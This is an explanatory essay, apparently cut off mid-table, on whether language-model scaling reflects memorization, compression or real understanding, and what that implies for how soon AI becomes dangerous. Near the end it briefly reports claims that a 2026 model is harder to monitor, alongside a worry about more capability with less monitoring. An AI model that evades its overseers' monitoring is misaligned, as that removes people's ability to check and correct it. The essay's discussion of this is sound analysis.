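# Do memorization, compression and interpolation explain away AI scaling, and what follows for how soon AI becomes dangerous?

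## The argument from scaling curves to near-term danger

Large language models learn to predict text. Since about 2020, researchers have known that the predictions improve at a regular rate as the models grow and train on more text with more computing power. Many people in the field conclude that if the improvement continues, AI systems with broad and dangerous abilities may be only a few years away. Critics mostly accept the measurements but deny that they show growing intelligence. They argue that a bigger model has just memorized more, or holds a better summary of the internet, or fills the gaps between its training examples more smoothly. Which dangers to expect, and how soon, depends a good deal on who is right.

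### Prediction, loss and the stages of training

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, each usually a word or part of one. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Engineers repeat this over a large corpus of web pages, books and code. They call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model.

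The score in this exercise is the loss, which for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. The average loss over a long text measures how poorly the model predicts that text. It also measures compression, because a standard coding technique can turn any predictor into a file compressor, and a lower loss gives a shorter file.

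Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an approach typical of its time. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 to predict the next token, then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to guide further training. The base and fine-tuned models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so OpenAI attributed the exam abilities mainly to pretraining. Newer systems get much more post-training. Reasoning models go through reinforcement learning mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, and learn to write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The scaling laws that started the debate cover only pretraining.

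### A scaling law in numbers

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in computing power ("compute" for short). Under a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always divides the output by the same amount, wherever one starts. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the formula that most later work starts from:

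$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, because no one can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training data.

The original constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points back off a published plot and refitted the curve. They traced the error to an optimizer that had stopped too early and to rounding in the printed values. Their version has $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. With 20 training tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio on their fit, it gives:

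| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Same uncertainty as a choice among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 12.6 equally likely tokens |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.82 | 6.2 |

Compute grows with parameters times tokens, so it rises a hundredfold from each row to the next across the first three rows. Each step removes a little over half of the remaining distance to the floor, and halving that distance takes about fifty times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes more generally that small exponents turn huge increases in compute into modest reductions in loss. The formula doesn't show whether the step from 2.13 to 1.96 is slight or momentous, which is what most of the dispute is about.

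### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument from such curves to near-term danger needs four premises.

1. Loss falls predictably with scale.
2. Lower loss brings broader ability.
3. Broad enough ability is dangerous.
4. The needed scale is close.

Premise 1 has the best evidence. OpenAI fitted a law of this kind to runs with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used that law to predict the model's final loss accurately. More recently, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of a family of research models, reports a forecast registered in advance that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter run. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run.

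The regularity holds only under certain conditions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for it in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula above predicts worse the further one extrapolates it in compute. So premise 1 is a solid empirical trend rather than a law of nature, and it applies to well-tuned models over ranges close to those already measured.

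Premise 3 combines at least two worries. One is that people might misuse a capable system, and OpenAI already listed disinformation, cybersecurity and proliferation among the risks of GPT-4. The other is that AI systems might take over so much of the work of AI research that each advance speeds up the next. Premise 4 depends on money, chips and data, and also on how low the loss must fall before the danger begins, which forecasters have to estimate from evidence other than loss curves.

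### Memorization, compression and interpolation

Critics attribute the gains from scaling to memorization, compression or interpolation. These are separate claims, though people often treat them as the same, and each weakens the argument from scaling curves to near-term danger in a different way.

Memorization means that the model stores particular training examples, or fixed templates for solving a type of problem, and retrieves them. The storage need not be word for word. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from partly overlapping sequences in its training data. If a lower loss reflects only a larger store, premise 2 fails, because the bigger model can answer more questions than the smaller one but still only those that somebody has already answered.

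Lossy compression means keeping a smaller, approximate version of the data, from which the original can be only partly restored. Language models must do some of this. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their formula, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for every parameter, which is too much text to keep whole. Compression is a serious objection to premise 2 if the model keeps only a blurred copy of the text, but not if it keeps explanations from which the details follow. A subtler objection is that even if the model holds the knowledge, it may not have been able to discover any of it. This challenges premise 3, since some of the worst dangers may require discovery and not just wide reading.

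Strictly, a model interpolates when a new case lies geometrically between its training cases, as a point on a line lies between two others. In argument, people usually use the word more loosely, to mean that the model answers by blending cases it knows. In both senses the answer can be new, so saying that a model interpolates is a weaker criticism than saying that it memorizes. The critic denies only that the method works on cases that differ in kind from the training data. If the critic is right, premise 2 holds only for cases of the same kind as the training data, and premise 3 is doubtful for any danger that depends on other cases.

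None of these claims bears on premise 1. They also don't fully refute premise 3, because a model that has only stored the instructions for an attack can still give them to someone who wants them.

### Why a smooth curve does not establish premise 2

It is tempting to think that anything so regular must reflect something deep. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, gives a reason to resist. He analysed about the simplest learner imaginable, a lookup table. It stores every labelled item it meets, recalls the label when the same item returns, and fails on anything new. Its expected error after $n$ examples is the chance that the next item is one it has never met:

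$$\sum_i \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^n$$

where $\theta_i$ is the frequency of item $i$. Now suppose that the items follow Zipf's law, as words in a text roughly do, so that the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(a+1)}$ for some positive $a$. After $n$ examples the common items are all in the table, and most of the remaining error comes from items with a frequency near $1/n$. Work this through and the error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta = a/(1+a)$. If $a$ is 0.25, then $\beta$ is 0.2, and ten times the data cuts the error by about 37%, every time. That is a clean power law from a learner that cannot generalize at all. Hutter left open whether so bare a model has any real-world relevance, but it is enough to break the inference from a smooth curve to growing understanding.

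Interpolation produces power laws too, and the theory comes partly from Kaplan, who had co-led the work on the language-model curves. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats the data as lying on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions. A larger model divides the surface into smaller patches and fits each one separately. Halving the width of the patches takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, so the loss falls as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of about $4/d$. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the account to the amount of data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. The prediction worked well for networks trained to imitate other networks, but they called the relationship "less clear" for image classifiers on standard datasets.

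A learner that finds rules also improves with data. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) replaces Hutter's isolated items with data generated by a hierarchy of hidden rules. The error then depends on how many rules the learner has enough examples to detect. Lookup, blending and rule-finding can all produce falling error, so falling error alone does not show which of them a language model is doing.

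Evidence for premise 2 has to come from tests of ability, and it is mixed. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, but used it more efficiently and beat Gopher on most tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it gained 18 points in conceptual physics and lost 5 in college mathematics, though the drop may be noise because both mathematics scores were not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

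Some of that unpredictability comes from the tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model puts on the wrong options. A model can give the right answer more probability and still get the question wrong if a wrong option gains probability too. Average scores also hide differences between areas. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares 255 models and finds that scale helps some academic subjects and some varieties of English more than others.

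The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on a finding that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, whatever their size or architecture. This supports premise 2 better, because if the finding holds up, loss tracks ability and the curves can't be dismissed as bookkeeping. But it doesn't let us predict which abilities will appear at which loss. It also holds only for a fixed corpus, and *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise finds that the relationship between training loss and test loss depends mainly on the choice of pretraining data. Both camps can accept this, since a model would depend heavily on its training data whether it memorized or understood it.

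### Patel's Believer and Skeptic

Almost all of this was already in dispute by December 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay in the form of a debate between two invented characters. In Patel (2023), *Will scaling work?*, the Believer starts from premise 1. The trend has lasted for eight orders of magnitude, so why not eight more? The Skeptic replies that "we don't actually care directly about performance on next-token prediction", at which models already beat people. When the Believer points to rising benchmark scores, the Skeptic pulls out a few MMLU questions. One asks who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. Why should it impress anyone that a model trained on the internet knows that? On SWE-bench, which asks a model to complete real changes to software, GPT-4 managed 1.7%. (That number predates reasoning models and is no guide to what current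 systems can do.)

The Believer and the Skeptic then turn to compression. The Believer argues that the most efficient compression of a physics textbook, the one that best predicts how an unfinished argument will continue, is an understanding of the physics. The Skeptic replies that Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity, and that Einstein with relativity is not a more intelligent system than Einstein without it. In a language model, the training procedure did the compressing, so it isn't clear why the model should be credited with the ability of the process that made it. This is a good objection, and showing that a model has a lower loss doesn't answer it.

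On premise 4, the Believer argues that scaling up GPT-4 another 10,000-fold would cost less than one percent of world GDP. The Skeptic objects that there is too little data. On a rough estimate, an AI would need 100,000 times as much text as is available to learn to write a sound scientific paper. Models might generate their own training material, as game-playing programs do, but the rules of Go determine who won, and there is no comparable way to check new reasoning. The Believer replies that once a model gets a hard problem right one time in a hundred, trainers can reward that success, and the rate climbs. Later developments have supported this reply, since reasoning models are trained in much this way. The Skeptic's rejoinder, that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already had, is still debated.

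Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. He also thought it fairly clear that a model at the irreducible loss could automate most cognitive labour, which is the extreme case of premise 2. He admitted that the theoretical reasons to expect scaling to keep working were murky.

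People who argue about this now hold roughly three positions. The deflationary position, developed most fully by the AI researcher François Chollet, is that scaling gives models more memory and better interpolation, so their performance on familiar tasks climbs while their ability to master unfamiliar ones lags far behind. Opponents of this view hold that better compression brings understanding, because beyond some point a model can predict text better only by capturing whatever produced it. People in between accept that the models have real understanding but say they cannot yet learn as people do, from little experience and while doing the work.

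## The view that scaling buys memory and interpolation

The best-known statement of the deflationary position is "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. The *New Yorker* published it in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chiang based his argument on compression. François Chollet, who set out his case most fully in 2024, went further and gave reasons why more scale would not help.

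### Chiang's photocopier

Chiang begins with a Xerox machine. In 2013 the staff of a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house and noticed that the copy labelled all three rooms as 14.13 square metres, though the original gave 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42. A modern copier scans the page and compresses the scan before printing. This one saved space by storing a single patch for parts of the image that looked alike and printing it in every matching place, and the three labels looked alike enough to share a patch. The wrong numbers were printed sharply, so there was no smudging to warn the reader.

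Chiang thinks a language model treats text in much this way, and he compares it to a JPEG, an image format that saves space by discarding fine detail. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) summed up the analogy on his weblog by describing ChatGPT as a very lossy compression of a vast amount of information that fills the gaps with grammatical interpolation. On this view, hallucinations, the false statements that models make fluently, are compression artifacts. Where detail is missing, the model fills in something that fits the surroundings, and readers can detect the error only by comparing the output with the original.

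The analogy also explains why the output looks like understanding. Teachers think a pupil understands the textbook better if she puts it in her own words than if she repeats it word for word. A model that has lost the exact wording has to paraphrase, so it seems to understand more than one that could reproduce the text perfectly.

Chiang accepted that compression can involve understanding, since the most compact way to store a great many worked sums is to know arithmetic. But he pointed out that GPT-3 evidently didn't know arithmetic, because its accuracy collapsed as the numbers got longer. Evidence that a model had found the rules would count against that part of his case. His practical conclusion was narrow. According to TWIML AI's *Writers*, a response to the essay, he argued that ChatGPT is not a useful tool for writers. A few months later, in a remark that Willison also recorded, Chiang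 said that choosing a different name for artificial intelligence in the 1950s might have avoided a lot of confusion.

The analogy works better for facts than for tasks. When it was released, ChatGPT could roughly turn a floor plan into a sonnet, which a photocopier can't do. Anyone who calls the model a memory has to explain what it remembers that makes this possible.

### Stored programs

Chollet argues that a model stores procedures as well as facts. In October 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes, he compared a language model to a database of millions of "vector programs", small procedures encoded as numbers, and a prompt to a search query. The database is continuous, so a slightly different prompt retrieves a procedure that behaves almost the same. Chollet calls the model an interpolative memory because it blends what it retrieves with neighbouring entries.

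Chollet gave the full argument in June 2024 in an interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He was then a researcher at Google, known for the deep-learning library Keras. The same day, he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a million-dollar prize for solving ARC, a set of small visual puzzles that Chollet had designed to resist memorization.

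Chollet did not dispute scaling laws, but he argued that the extra compute was improving performance on benchmarks that reward memory. Some of these benchmarks plainly test knowledge, like a school exam. Others are meant to test reasoning, but a model can pass them by memorizing a finite set of reasoning patterns and reapplying them.

Patel gave him an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems on which models already scored about 95%. A class has 30 students. One-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are another age? The three groups have 6, 10 and 3 students, which leaves 11. Patel said that a model surely has to reason about fractions and combine several calculations to solve this.

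Chollet replied that it depends on what one means by reasoning. A solver might have a template for this kind of puzzle that subtracts the stated fractions of a total and reports the remainder. It recognizes the puzzle, puts in the new numbers and runs the template. Chollet was willing to call that reasoning, but his own name for it was "program fetching". A solver without a template has to build a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones. He called this program synthesis, considered it much harder, and said that language models could hardly do it.

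A model could get the classroom problem right by either process, so he needed cases where the two would produce different results. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, because worked examples on the internet use those numbers, but failed at nine. A shift of nine is no harder than three for anyone who knows the general procedure. This is the right kind of evidence because it distinguishes a stored special case from a rule, but he was speaking in an interview about the models of early 2024 and gave no error rates.

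### Skill, intelligence and a changing world

Chollet draws his main distinction from this picture, between skill, which is performance at a task, and intelligence, which is the ability to master a new task quickly from very little data. He says a larger database of programs makes a system more skilful, more useful and more widely applicable, but "you are not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to* reports a later talk in which he compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to places that have none.

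Chollet gave Patel two reasons why training on more tasks is not enough. The space of possible tasks is infinite, so training on millions of them still covers zero percent of the whole. And the world changes daily, so tomorrow's tasks are not available to train on. Many insects can rely on hard-wired behaviour because their surroundings are stable enough for the right responses to evolve in advance. Human life is not that stable, so we evolved the ability to learn.

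The point about infinity proves less than it seems to, because a child who has learned to add can do any sum despite having seen zero percent of all possible sums. The more important question is how far a learner can generalize beyond its examples, and Chollet makes a stronger claim about that. He says a neural network is a big curve fitted to data, and a curve can generalize only near the data. He wants to combine it with a search through explicit programs, which can find a general rule from one or two examples. There are too many possible programs to search without guidance, so he would use the network's guesses to guide the search.

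Patel challenged the local limit, and Chollet conceded a good deal. He agreed that networks first memorize and then, with more training, sometimes find a simpler solution that generalizes. He also agreed that language models generalize to some degree, because they have too few parameters to store everything separately and must build new programs out of reusable parts. He accepted that interpolation can be creative and that people mostly use a mixture of pattern matching and reasoning. When Patel suggested that the models were on the early part of a spectrum that leads to human intelligence, Chollet said "I think so", which is hard to reconcile with "not one bit". When Patel asked why the process had to stop at local generalization, Chollet returned to the curve. Elsewhere in the conversation he kept pointing to ARC, whose simple puzzles children could solve but models with far more knowledge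 than any person could not. His case for the limit therefore rested more on a test result, which could change, than on a theorem.

### If everything is in distribution

Patel's best objection is that this limit may not matter, even if it is real. Language models have read nearly the whole internet, so a task that would be new to a person may be familiar to them, and they wouldn't need to handle novelty to do it. Later in the interview, he imagined a company that records the screens of every remote worker and trains a model on the recordings. He asked whether it would still be memorization if the model then did all their jobs and generated trillions of dollars of output.

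Chollet said that memorization can automate almost anything "as long as it's a static distribution", that is, as long as the tasks stay the same. Asked whether most jobs are like that, he said that potentially many are, but that software development is not. He said a boss who had unknowingly hired a language model as a programmer would find out "probably on the first day", and he predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. More generally, he argued that intelligence becomes necessary as soon as one has to deal with change, novelty and uncertainty. A traveller could memorize every route if the map were complete and never changed, but nobody has such a map of the future.

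This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a model trained once could do everything forever. It is weaker if the developer collects new examples and updates the model every few months, which keeps it fairly current. The reply's force then depends on how much important work changes faster than that, which neither man tried to estimate. Even if the reply is right, AI could still be dangerous, since a system that can do most existing jobs from memory could transform an economy, or help an attacker use known methods, without being intelligent in Chollet's sense.

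### Marcus and LeCun

Two other prominent critics reach similar conclusions about scaling for different reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly a decade that AI systems should build explicit symbolic models of the world, with objects, rules and relations that a program can manipulate. He worries mainly about reliability, because a system without such a model may do very well on one problem and fail on a close variant.

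OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It did very well on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's benchmark, which asks the player to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. While playing, the model wrote down the rules and state of each game in a compact notation of its own. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and "extraordinarily vindicating". He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. A few days later, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria for general intelligence that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage (Diario TI, *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la*, 2026).

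This partly vindicates Marcus, who had said for years that symbolic models matter, because a leading system was now using them. But as he says, outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they can't tell whether OpenAI built in something symbolic or Astra learned to use such models in training. If Astra learned it in training, the episode also supports the people he was arguing against.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to what the models learn from and what they learn to predict. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he argued that text conveys only a small part of what people and animals know about the world, which they learn mostly by watching and acting. He wants systems that predict what will happen next at an abstract level, leaving out unpredictable detail, and use those predictions to plan. Unlike Chollet's ideal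 system, which could in principle learn from symbols on a grid, LeCun's has to learn mostly from something other than text.

### What would change Chollet's mind, and what has

Unlike most critics, Chollet said in advance what would change his mind. He told Patel that he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. Patel asked whether we would be on track for AGI if a model scored 80% on ARC within a year. Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided that nobody had trained it on material meant to anticipate the test, but he was pretty sceptical that it would happen. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarizes a keynote he gave that August, in which he called the apparent progress of language models in some of their weak areas superficial and brittle.

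Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC within the organizers' cost limit, and 87.5% with far more computing. OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, so it is debatable whether the result met the proviso. Chollet gave this little weight. In statements that Willison collected, he credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and said that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. In January 2025 he wrote that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning something other than pure memorized skill, but is little indication of how much.

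To explain o3's success, Chollet speculated that it searches through many possible chains of written reasoning, guided by the underlying language model, until it finds one that solves the task. On this reading, each chain is a program in ordinary language, so o3 does program synthesis, much as he had recommended, and the earlier models that failed were still just memories. He has kept this view. The Decoder reports him saying that pretrained models had grown enormously while their ARC scores rose to only about 10%, and that the advance came from methods that let a model adapt while it works on the problem. The abstract of a workshop talk by Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, opens with the claim that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

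This is partly a change of mind and partly a change of label. Chollet had always said that pretraining alone would not be enough, and the record so far favours him. But in the 2024 interview, Patel also raised a version of the Believer's argument, that rewarding successful reasoning could fairly easily add what pretraining lacked. Chollet answered that this was the "very hard and unobvious part". Reasoning models were solving his puzzles before the end of that year. He was right that something was missing, but he overestimated how hard it would be to add, and that mistake matters more for estimating when dangerous systems will arrive.

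The pattern repeated in 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in the spring, the top models scored below 1%, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's comment that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. By September Astra had reached 62.7% with a standard setup and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before his foundation published it, calls this a step-function change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not AGI. It also says the foundation had wrongly expected people to keep an advantage in how few actions they need to work out a new game. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

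Several of Chollet's claims were predictions that could fail. Some did, and the one about software engineers runs until 2029. Other parts of his position can't fail in this way. "Skill is not intelligence" is a definition, so no score can refute it. His explanation by retrieval is almost as hard to refute. Patel described how Google's Gemini 1.5, given a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, could translate into it. Chollet assumed that the model had found the required template in its training data. He may have been right, but he named no template and an outsider can't search the data to check, so he could explain any success the same way. Coding raises the same difficulty. According to Summify's summary of a 2026 interview, Chollet attributes the success of coding agents to reward signals that a computer can verify, such as software tests, and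 not necessarily to higher fluid intelligence. He may well be right about the cause, but that doesn't make the agents less capable.

### What the critics conclude about danger

In November 2023 Chollet drew a policy conclusion from his view of language models as databases. As Willison quotes him, reckless deployment of potentially harmful applications might need regulation, as with any software, and so might monopolistic behaviour by some language model providers. But he said the technology itself needed no more regulation than databases or transistors do, and that capping model size or training compute would be as pointless as capping the size of databases.

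If a bigger model is only a bigger store, its size is a poor measure of hazard. But a store of working procedures that anyone can run in plain English differs from a store of records, and the following year Chollet himself told Patel how much such a store could automate. The comparison also predates the reasoning models that he now says have some fluid intelligence, so it can't be assumed to apply to them.

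His scepticism about scaling is also not a forecast that AGI is far away, since someone can think that pretraining won't lead to AGI and still expect a different method to work soon. In 2024 he called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI and blamed OpenAI for setting the field back five to ten years by ending open publication and drawing everyone into the same line of work. Yet a summary on Summify reports that he predicts AGI by 2030, though this is second-hand and deserves some caution.

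Marcus is more worried and wrote, "I doubt the world is ready." His worry follows from his criticism. Because outsiders don't know what is inside Astra, he is less confident about what it can and can't do and what new risks it may bring. He also noted reports that it is easier to align than earlier systems but harder to monitor, and he would rather not have more capability with less monitoring.

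## The view that better compression brings understanding

Chiang and Chollet treat compression as a reason to think less of language models, but Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, successive chief scientists of OpenAI, have drawn the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model can't keep getting better at predicting text it has never seen unless it captures more of what produced that text, such as the grammar, the facts, the arithmetic and the writer's intentions. If they are right, a falling loss curve shows growing understanding, and a steeper fall is a warning that AI may become dangerous sooner.

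### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, worked out the best code lengths in 1948. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ should take $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

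Most tokens then deserve a fraction of a bit, which nobody can send. Arithmetic coding solves this by turning the whole text into a single number. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the actual first token, divides that among the possible second tokens, and carries on. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval 1/64 wide. Picking out a number in that interval takes about six bits, which is the sum of the three prices (1, 2 and 3). In general:

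$$\text{length in bits} \approx -\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The overhead is at most two bits for the entire text, however long. The receiver runs the same model, rebuilds the same intervals and recovers the tokens exactly. Conversely, anyone with a good compressor can make a predictor by assigning a probability of about $2^{-\ell}$ to a continuation that compresses to $\ell$ bits.

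This compression is lossless, unlike the kind Chiang described. He was writing about how much of the training text survives in the model's weights. Loss on held-out text, meaning text kept out of training, measures how much extra information the model needs to reproduce new text exactly. Storing more training passages lowers this loss only to the extent that the new text repeats them.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay that Pachocki published in November 2026, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a 2026 model on a held-out set of the company's code. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the charted values are averages of negative natural logarithms, so dividing them by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) converts them to bits. The results are 1.31 bits per token for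 GPT-4 and 1.10 for the newer model. At those rates, a million tokens of code would compress to about 164 kilobytes with GPT-4 and 137 with the newer model.

That is a saving of about 16%, which doesn't sound like much. But the advantage multiplies with every token. Over a run of 20 tokens, perhaps two lines of code, the newer model gives the actual text about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 does. (Both losses are far below the floor of 1.82 in the formula for Chinchilla. There is no contradiction, because code is more predictable than web text and every dataset has its own floor.)

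### From Solomonoff to Sutskever

The link between compression and understanding is older than language models. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far, $x$, and gives a program of $\ell(p)$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

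Here $U$ is the computer that runs the programs. Each program's prediction of what comes next counts in proportion to its weight. Suppose the data are the first million digits of pi. A program that lists them needs over three million bits, while one that calculates them needs a few thousand at most. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the program that calculates the digits outweighs the one that lists them by a factor roughly a million digits long. Solomonoff later proved that if some program generates the data, even with chance involved, his predictor's total squared error never exceeds a bound proportional to the length of the shortest such program.

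So the ideal compressor uses rules rather than lists wherever there is a rule to find. But nobody can build it, because no procedure can determine what every possible program will output. The result also concerns only the best possible compression. A real model that is far from that optimum might improve most easily by storing a longer list. We therefore can't use Solomonoff's theory to work out how much of the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 came from better rules.

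Marcus Hutter, who used a lookup table to show that a learner without any rules can produce a power law, is also a leading promoter of Solomonoff's idea. He built a theory of an ideal intelligent agent on it. In 2006 he launched a prize for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing it well requires intelligence. The size of the decompression program counts toward the total, so entrants gain nothing by storing the text in the program.

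Sutskever applied the idea to pretraining in a 2023 talk, returning to a thought he had had in 2016, The Decoder reports. Theory already showed that supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, gives good results on new cases if the training error is small and the model's capacity is right. Learning from unlabelled data had no such guarantee. Sutskever proposed treating it as compressing two datasets together. If they share patterns, a good compressor makes the joint file shorter than the two separate files combined, and the saving measures what they share. If one dataset is the internet and the other comes from a task that somebody cares about, a strong enough compressor would extract from the internet whatever helps with the task, even if the task wasn't specified in advance.

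The same year he gave a more everyday example. Near the end of a detective novel, the detective is about to name the culprit. A reader can predict the name by following the plot, but not just by absorbing the style of detective novels. The example is a persuasive illustration of how prediction can demand understanding, though it doesn't show that any given model predicts the name that way.

### What early tests found

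In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested language models as compressors. They connected Chinchilla to an arithmetic coder and gave it a gigabyte of Wikipedia in 2,048-byte chunks. It shrank the text about twelvefold, a result that *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) takes as its starting point. The common compression program gzip shrinks it about threefold. More surprisingly, by the paper's headline figures, Chinchilla compressed fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%, although it was trained mainly on text. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3%.

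Those figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far too much for compressing a one-gigabyte file under Hutter's rules. The comparison is more favorable for the training corpus. The refitted formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97 nats, or 2.85 bits, per token, so its 1.4 trillion training tokens would compress to about 500 gigabytes. Adding the weights brings the total to 640 gigabytes, against perhaps 5,600 for the raw text, so the model still compresses its corpus well. Storing passages word for word couldn't achieve that, though storing a large stock of templates might.

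In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether better compressors are also more capable, using about 30 public base models from different organizations. They used average scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics as a stand-in for intelligence. They measured compression by how many bits per character each model needed for text of a matching kind, such as code for the coding benchmarks, chosen to be too new for the models to have trained on. In each area, scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

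This is better evidence for premise 2 than a smooth loss curve, because it ties prediction of unseen text to performance and holds for models trained on different data. But larger and better-funded models do better at both compression and benchmarks, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. Chollet would also answer that these benchmarks reward a bigger store of facts and templates, in which case the correlation connects compression with skill but not with intelligence as he defines it.

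### Pachocki's loss curve

Until late 2026, outsiders could run such comparisons only on public models. Pachocki's essay then reported the base-model losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. He describes modern AI development as building a large computer, using it to train a compressor on a very large dataset, and then using various techniques to bring out the abilities the compressor already has. He calls the base model an "intelligence substrate" and argues that progress in pretraining is likely to stay informative after today's benchmarks become useless.

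He also matched levels of loss with abilities, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* sets out in detail. With the conversion to bits added, the levels are:

| Log-perplexity | Bits per token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
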